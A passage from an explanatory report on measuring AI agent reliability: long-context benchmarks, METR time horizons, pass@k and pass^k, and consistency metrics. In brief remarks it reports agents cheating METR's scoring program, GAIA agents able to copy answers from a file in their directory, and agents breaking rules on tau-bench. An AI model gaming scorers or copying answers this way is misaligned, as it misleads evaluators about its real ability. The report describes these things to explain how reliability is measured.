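| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5% | 26.0% |

GPT-4.1's score fell about four times as much on HotpotQA as on SQuAD. Dhara and Sheth conclude that reasoning over several facts is especially vulnerable to irrelevant text. But a 256-token passage around the answer may leave out the other fact that a HotpotQA question needs. A model that sees only that passage can often guess the answer from it, and guessing gets harder as other passages are added. The lengths are also short by current standards, since 2,048 tokens fill about 0.2% of a million-token window. GPT-5 scored 98% on two-fact questions at about 250,000 tokens, so a second step need not cause failures in a stronger model when the filler is dissimilar.

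The number of items to process affects difficulty separately from length. Paulsen's tests of totals did not separate the two, but *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) does so by adding noise to each item. The noise more than doubled the average length, but success rates stayed about the same when the number of items did not change. So when the lawyer asks for every price clause in 300 contracts, the number of contracts may matter more than the number of pages.

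### Agents whose context grows as they work

An agent starts with a short instruction, and every file it opens and tool it uses adds to its context. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested how agents handle this growth on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but gave the agent more data to work through, such as extra courses and emails. They measured the size of this data by the number of tokens an agent would need to read, and ran each task five times at each size. A run counted as a success only if the final files matched the correct result.

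| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

At a reliability level of 80%, Claude Opus 4.5 has an effective limit of 32K, and the other three models have none. Even Claude's limit is uncertain, because 63 successes in 75 runs support a claim of only about 75% reliability at 95% confidence, and less if runs of the same task tend to fail together.

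These drops are much steeper than those in the retrieval tests, partly because a larger environment also gives the agent more work. If an agent copies each exam correctly 99% of the time, it will complete a list of four 96% of the time, but a list of 40 only 67% of the time.

Some agents also filled their context windows. At the 128K size, Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 433,000 tokens, more than twice its 200K window. When the window filled, the software dropped the oldest text, so the agent had to look things up again. GPT-5.2 averaged 141,000 tokens in a 400K window, so a full window does not explain most of its decline.

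The logs also contain other kinds of failure. One agent, which had to search a shop's catalog of more than 200 products, stopped after finding no match in the first 100. Another read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Others ignored an instruction to keep the column names in a file. Beyond a size of about 96K, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. An agent that stops early fails because it never loaded the text it needed, and a test that puts all the text in the input cannot detect this kind of failure.

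Zeng and colleagues also tried ways of keeping the context small. The method that helped most consistently was letting the agent write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. At the 128K size, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%, and both models used fewer tokens. With 75 runs per setting, the standard error is about 5 points, so the smaller gains from other methods could be due to chance.

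Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% with the basic harness and 49.3% with Anthropic's version of the programming method. In Anthropic's ready-made agent harness it scored only 26.7%, because it kept starting helper agents without giving them the tools they needed.

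## Success rates on longer tasks

The longer office tasks in the previous section mostly gave agents more of the same work. Other jobs, such as debugging a program in which every fix exposes a new fault, are long because each step depends on the last. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, rates agents on jobs like these. METR's time horizons are among the few widely quoted AI figures that come with a reliability level.

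### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts an agent will complete at a given success rate. The test suite behind the figures below has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and a program can score the results.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

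The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs. METR checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program and rescores them. Every run counts as either a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

logit p = β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). When t equals h₅₀, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so h₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, or odds of four to one.

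### What the hours refer to

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need for the task, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete.

A 12-hour time horizon doesn't cover every 12-hour job. METR timed people who had little background in each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would have been quicker. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By that reasoning, the lawyer's search through 300 contracts is a short task repeated, and we would learn little about it from a time horizon.

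A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again doesn't help a user whose task is in the third that always failed.

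### Working out a 99% horizon

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its curve puts the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two figures are enough to compute the slope. The 50% horizon is 10.3 times the 80% horizon, or 3.36 doublings. At 80%, logit p is ln 4, or 1.386, so

β = 1.386 / 3.36 = 0.413

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. At 99% success, logit p is ln 99, or 4.595, so the 99% horizon is 4.595 / 0.413 = 11.1 doublings below the 50% horizon. Since the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 19 seconds.

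That figure is unreliable. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top of the range separately from the middle. It also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

METR showed how strong this effect is by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet the change lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 while raising the 80% horizon to over 2 hours.

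A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Before the correction, the horizons for Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

The last column of this table repeats the 99% calculation for several versions of the Opus 4.6 curve:

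| Version of the curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the March correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 9 seconds |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| Corrected and adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 71 seconds |
| The same, with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 2 minutes |
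| Corrected, with every task under 15 minutes a success | 9 h | over 2 h | about 4 minutes |

The 50% horizons differ by a factor of less than two, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 20. The version with one slope for all models is arguably the best, since METR found that this kind of curve most accurately predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with 26 models.

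They also found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. On the corrected curve, the 90% and 95% horizons of Opus 4.6 are 18 minutes and 5 minutes. Both fall within this range, so a small error in the success rate would change either horizon a lot.

### A constant chance of failure

A simpler model gives a much more generous answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. The success rate then falls exponentially with length:

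p = 2^(−t / h₅₀)

The 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a web version of the paper, suggests that this pattern arises because a task may consist of many steps, and failure at any one can end the attempt.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it. These are the horizons for Opus 4.6 under the two models, if both start from the same 50% horizon:

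| Reliability level | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 95% | 5 min | 53 min |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 min |

Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's original data well, but has since dropped the idea, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as it gets further into a task. Agents do worse than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones. For Opus 4.6, the gap at the 80% horizon is large. METR's alternative curves at most about doubled the 80% horizons of recent models, which would take Opus 4.6 to 2 hours 20 minutes, well short of the 3 hours 51 minutes that a constant rate predicts.

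Survival analysts handle a changing risk with the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter κ:

p = 2^(−(t / h₅₀)^κ)

The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, gives κ values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The 99% horizon is about 0.009 of the 50% horizon at a κ of 0.9 and about 0.0009 at 0.6, a tenfold difference from a modest change in κ. In METR's tests on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as the logistic one, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either.

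Differences between tasks could explain the falling risk even if the risk within each task were constant. An agent that has got through the first hour's worth of work is more likely to be on a task that suits it. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which fits this explanation.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That is close to the 299 straight successes that the zero-failure formula requires for 99% reliability at 95% confidence. If each band spanned a factor of four, covering one second to 20 hours would take eight bands and about 2,400 tasks, ten times as many as METR has. METR's suite includes 66 very short tasks, and succeeding on all of them would show only about 95.6% reliability at the same confidence level.

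Faulty tasks would do the same harm as wrong answer keys. To measure a 99% horizon, METR wants far fewer than 1% of tasks to be faulty, because if 2% were, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR also says the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to complete them.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. That similarity is weak evidence, because both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve. Better performance on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by flattening the curve. A user would need to know the length of the 99% horizon today, which can't be worked out from a shared growth rate. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

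### How precise the published horizons are

Even at a 50% success rate, the uncertainty is wide. METR computes its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. An engineer who rated the model the way aircraft makers rate an alloy would use the lower end of the interval and promise about 5 hours at a 50% success rate.

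The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon more than the choice of curve does. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in early 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a few tasks about optimizing code and training runs, which the model is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

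Only 31 tasks in the expanded suite take people 8 hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. A strong model therefore fails too few tasks to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The published intervals are also calculated as if the human times were exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as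 the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what any one agent can do.

### Newer results and real work

METR's new round of measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the work-week figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, the models still fail half of such tasks.

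METR's update also covers work that a program cannot score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't carry over to jobs that depend on judgment.

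Records of real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that these agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By comparison, the much older Opus 4.6 succeeds at about 70% of three-hour tasks on METR's corrected curve.

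*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% reliability. An extrapolation of METR's trend gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from company data work out to about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

The size of that gap is doubtful. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a general index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. Impossible tasks have the same effect as broken test items. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent would have an 80% horizon much above zero. Still, even a gap a tenth as large would make the benchmark figure a poor guide to research work.

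### Human reliability as the reference

People also fail some of METR's tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the human testers' results gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes, and an estimated success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks. Some critics of fixed success-rate thresholds conclude that an agent's limit should be the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as a person. They argue that requiring 99% reliability would hold an agent to a far higher standard than the people it might replace can meet.

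This limit, T, is where the agent's curve crosses the human one:

log₂ T = (αA − αH) / (βA − βH)

The subscripts A and H stand for the agent and the humans, β is the slope as before, and α is β log₂ h₅₀, with times in minutes. For GPT-5, the curves cross at about 4 hours 30 minutes, roughly twice its 50% horizon in the same data. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks. At the crossing, both succeed only about 36% of the time, so an agent can match human reliability on these tasks without being dependable.

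The formula breaks down when the two slopes are nearly equal, because the denominator approaches zero. The slope for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost the same as the human slope, and its limit was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a steeper slope and a limit of 440 minutes. If better-motivated testers had succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the limit would drop to 36 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reversing their order.

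That assumption is reasonable. METR says that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, and that it chose the testers to measure how long tasks take, not how often people succeed. A human reference would need separate, carefully measured success rates from people with a real stake in the result.

Comparing an agent's success rate with a person's would also answer a different question than a fixed percentage would. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent or a contractor needs to know which of them fails less often. A customer who will bear the consequences of each failure needs to know the failure rate itself, and an agent that succeeds 36% of the time is no more useful to that customer if a person would do equally badly.

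An evaluator can avoid the crossing formula by having people judge the finished work against what they would expect from a colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. This result depends on how good those employees are, so another employer could reach a different verdict on the same tasks.

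## Consistency over repeated runs and changed conditions

An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks is much easier to work with than one that has a 50% chance on every attempt, because the user can learn which tasks to give it. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong. Evaluators have to run the same task several times to tell a consistent agent from an intermittent one.

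### At least one success, or all of them

For repeated attempts at a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and its pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. With eight attempts, its pass@8 is 99.99% and its pass^8 is 5.8%.

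A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent try three times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@3 is the right figure there. An airline can't handle refund requests this way, because each customer gets one answer. If three customers with identical cases write in, all three answers must be right. According to *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for agents that need this consistency.

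### Tasks that an agent always fails

The formulas assume that a failure on one attempt doesn't change the odds on the next. That is reasonable for a single task with a fixed success rate, but not for an average success rate over many tasks, because attempts at the hard ones fail repeatedly.

On tasks near its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest, as METR found. Suppose it solves each task in the varying third half the time. Its average is then 50%, and

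pass^k = 1/3 + (1/3) × 0.5^k

pass@k = 2/3 − (1/3) × 0.5^k

The next table compares this mixture with an agent that has an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task.

| Attempts | pass^k, mixture | pass^k, independent | pass@k, mixture | pass@k, independent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 0.4% | 66.5% | 99.6% |

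So the independent formula greatly underestimates the chance of succeeding on all k runs (pass^k) and greatly overestimates the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs (pass@k). The errors go in these directions whenever success rates differ between tasks and the formula is applied to their average.

In the mixture, one trial is also quite informative about the next. If the agent succeeds at a task, it has an 83% chance of succeeding on its next attempt at that task; if it fails, the chance is 17%. For the independent agent, the chance is 50% either way.

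The mixture formula applies to repeats of one task. If a user gives GPT-5 three different tasks picked at random, the chance that it solves all three is again 12.5%, because success on one doesn't make success on the others more likely.

METR's "every time" means six runs out of six. If GPT-5's true success rate on a task is 90%, it has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs, so the tasks it always solved probably include some that it would eventually fail. For large k, the true pass^k could be well below a third.

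### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task. One way to estimate pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power k:

(c/n)^k

Another is to count the ways of choosing k of the n runs, and find the share of those choices that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, the first formula gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The second gives 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs leaves out both failures.

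The first formula treats the observed 80% as the agent's true success rate, and errors in that rate don't cancel out. If the true rate is 80%, the correct pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs will sometimes all succeed, which raises the estimate to 100%, but an unlucky sample can't lower it below zero. Averaged over many sets of ten runs, the formula gives 28.7%. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the bias is the same for each of them.

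The second formula has no such bias if the runs are independent, since any chosen set of eight runs has a chance of p⁸ of being all successes. For a single task, though, it is hardly usable. With ten runs it can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and none is close to 16.8%. An evaluator should therefore average it over many tasks. The formula also needs at least k runs per task, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

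Both formulas give imprecise estimates when there are few runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs, a 90% confidence interval for the success rate is 49% to 96%, so the corresponding interval for pass^8 is 0.3% to 74%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, run code and read files, and the study used 165 of them. From τ-bench they took airline tasks, such as changing a booking for a simulated customer, but only 26 of the 50, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. (On all 50 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8%. On the clean 26, it scored 71.8%.)

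They measured four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, all based on the agent's stated confidence |
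| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the closest of these to pass^k. For T tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed, it is

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The preprint used a different formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored no higher than an even split. Four readers independently pointed this out, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction. The preprint's range of 30–75% for outcome consistency is therefore out of date. The tracker's averages over the two benchmarks now run from 0.55 to 0.87.

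The corrected formula still depends on the number of runs. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but because runs sometimes agree by chance, it scores an average of 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The formula for robustness to faults compares accuracy with injected faults to normal accuracy, and the one for rephrasing does the same with reworded instructions:

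R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. One that scores 20% under both conditions gets a perfect 1.00.

The predictability metrics use a confidence score from 0 to 100 that each agent gives after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports, say, 80% confidence succeeds on about 80% of those tasks. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score covers both, and is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence (as a fraction) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

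### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The τ-bench results in the table come from three Princeton pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from *Provider*, the page for Google's models.

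| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

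On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 59 points from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose by only 0.19. But Haiku already had a reliability of 0.70, so reliability had much less room to improve. GPT-5.5 closed about three-quarters of Haiku's gap to a perfect score in accuracy and a little over 60% of the gap in reliability, so by this measure reliability lagged only slightly.

Reliability lagged behind accuracy much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which halved the gap to a perfect score. Reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82, closing less than a fifth of its gap. GPT-5.5 had a reliability of only 0.79 and a consistency of 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, whereas an agent on the open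 web can go wrong in more ways.

The paper describes five runs of each task, but the τ-bench figures on the tracker fit three runs. Every accuracy matches a whole number of successes out of 78 (26 tasks × 3 runs), while most don't match any whole number out of 130 (26 tasks × 5 runs). If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had the same outcome every time on 21 of the 26 tasks. It must then have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, so its pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, was 69% or 73%. Cubing its accuracy, which treats failures as independent, would give 50%.

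By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku failed every time on 16 to 18 of the 19 tasks where its outcomes agreed. Consistent failure has some value because users can learn to avoid those tasks, but it wouldn't give an airline a reason to buy the agent.

Software faults can raise consistency too. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that GAIA agents had access to a file of answers in their own directory, and that a missing component had made them fail every task with an Excel file. Outcome consistency is high in both cases, because an agent that copies the answer always succeeds and one that can't open the file always fails. The researchers fixed both problems.

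Most models scored close to 1.00 for robustness to faults, but the test was mild. The test software triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls. In the paper's pseudocode, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. All three retries fail for 10.5% of faults, so only about 2.1% of calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no error in about two runs out of three.

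Rephrasing the instructions hurt performance more. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. GPT-5.5 lost none on τ-bench. However, some of the rewrites may have changed the task. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. A rewrite names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city, and asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent.

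Users differ in personality as well as wording. Agarwal and colleagues gave a customer-support agent the same tasks with simulated users of different personalities. On one task, its success rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. They ran only 19 simulations in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, so an agent might correctly report that it succeeds on 80% of tasks without being able to tell which ones it got wrong. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, and they acknowledge that agents may be less consistent at higher temperatures.

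### Equal weights and the missing safety score

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that giving each dimension a third of the total is a choice, and it can determine which model ranks higher. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tie at 0.81 on τ-bench. Doubling the weight of consistency puts GPT-5.2 ahead, and that weighting would suit the airline with identical refund requests. Gemini leads if the weight of predictability is doubled instead, which would suit a company that sends low-confidence cases to a person.

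The weights within each dimension also affect the overall reliability score. Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the total, while the Brier score makes up a third. If an agent's outcome consistency fell from 1.0 to 0.5, its overall reliability would drop by less than 0.06.

A reviewer on PREreview, a public site for research reviews, asked whether some of the preprint's metrics overlap, so that the total counts the same property twice. The metrics overlap more seriously with accuracy, which they are supposed to be independent of. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, and all the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Predictability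 also accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall gain from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. The part of reliability that doesn't simply follow accuracy has therefore improved even less than the total suggests.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total because an average would hide rare disasters. They prefer to treat it as a separate requirement, which makes sense, but their safety score is itself an average:

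R_saf = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1.0 for a high one. An agent that makes a minor mistake in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does something catastrophic in 1% of them. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, although it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases. The airline would learn more from the number of violations at each level, which the paper also charts. Those counts would still depend on the judgment of GPT-4o, which read the records and rated the violations. The PREreview reviewer points out that nobody has fully established how reliable GPT-4o is as a judge.

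### Whether higher accuracy will be enough

An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so better models might make separate reliability measures unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues answer that current agents are too far from perfect for this to apply. How close they would have to be depends on k. If an agent's average success rate is a, its pass^k is at least

1 − k(1 − a)

however its failures are spread over the tasks. At 99% accuracy, pass^5 is at least 95%, so a buyer who needs only that would have no reason to measure consistency separately. At 80%, the formula guarantees nothing. It also covers only repeated runs under the same conditions, and a model with 99% accuracy on clean instructions might do worse on messy ones.

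In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say high-stakes work without human review requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Among the ways they could be wrong, they list reliability continuing to rise in a straight line, which would bring it to 100% in about three years. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, but they offer no data for this. They also note that consistency isn't always desirable, since a writing assistant that produces the same story every time would be useless.

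The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All were much more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether reliability still lags behind accuracy.

Toloka's company blog post *GPT-5.6 got smarter... Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than the earlier GPT-5.5 on the same private tasks with matching settings, in both single and repeated runs. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 is less reliable in general, because Toloka tested the two models at different times and cannot rule out changes on the provider's servers, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

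## Consumer protection rules and cases on product specifications

A company that sells an AI agent can advertise either the agent's pass@3 or its pass^3, and pass@3 is always at least as high. Sellers of amplifiers, cars and computer parts have long had similar choices. In some markets, regulators have limited the choice by prescribing the test used to produce a figure. In most others, sellers can measure as they like, but a court or agency may later decide that a claim misled buyers.

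### Amplifier power

Before 1974, US manufacturers could measure an amplifier's power however they liked, and different tests gave different results for the same product. Some manufacturers advertised "music power". To estimate the power in normal use, a buyer had to deduct 10–25% from this figure and halve the rest, so 100 W of music power meant about 38–45 W.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, issued a rule on power output claims for amplifiers in 1974 and tightened it in 2024. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) explains why the original rule was not enough.

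An amplifier's measured power depends heavily on the speaker's impedance, its resistance to alternating current. In one of the FTC's examples, an amplifier delivers 550 W into 2 ohms but only 215 W into 8 ohms. Measured power also depends on how much distortion the tester allows. An amplifier might produce 20 W at 0.5% distortion and 30 W at 5%. A cheap amplifier may also reach full power only near 1 kHz, a pitch in the range of a trumpet, and produce less for the low notes of a bass or the high notes of a piccolo.

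The 1974 rule let manufacturers choose most of the test conditions but required sellers to disclose them. In 2000, the FTC dropped the disclosure requirement for media advertising but kept it for brochures and specification sheets. During a review that began in 2020, FTC staff found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with very different power figures. They confirmed from the specification sheets that the differences came from the test conditions.

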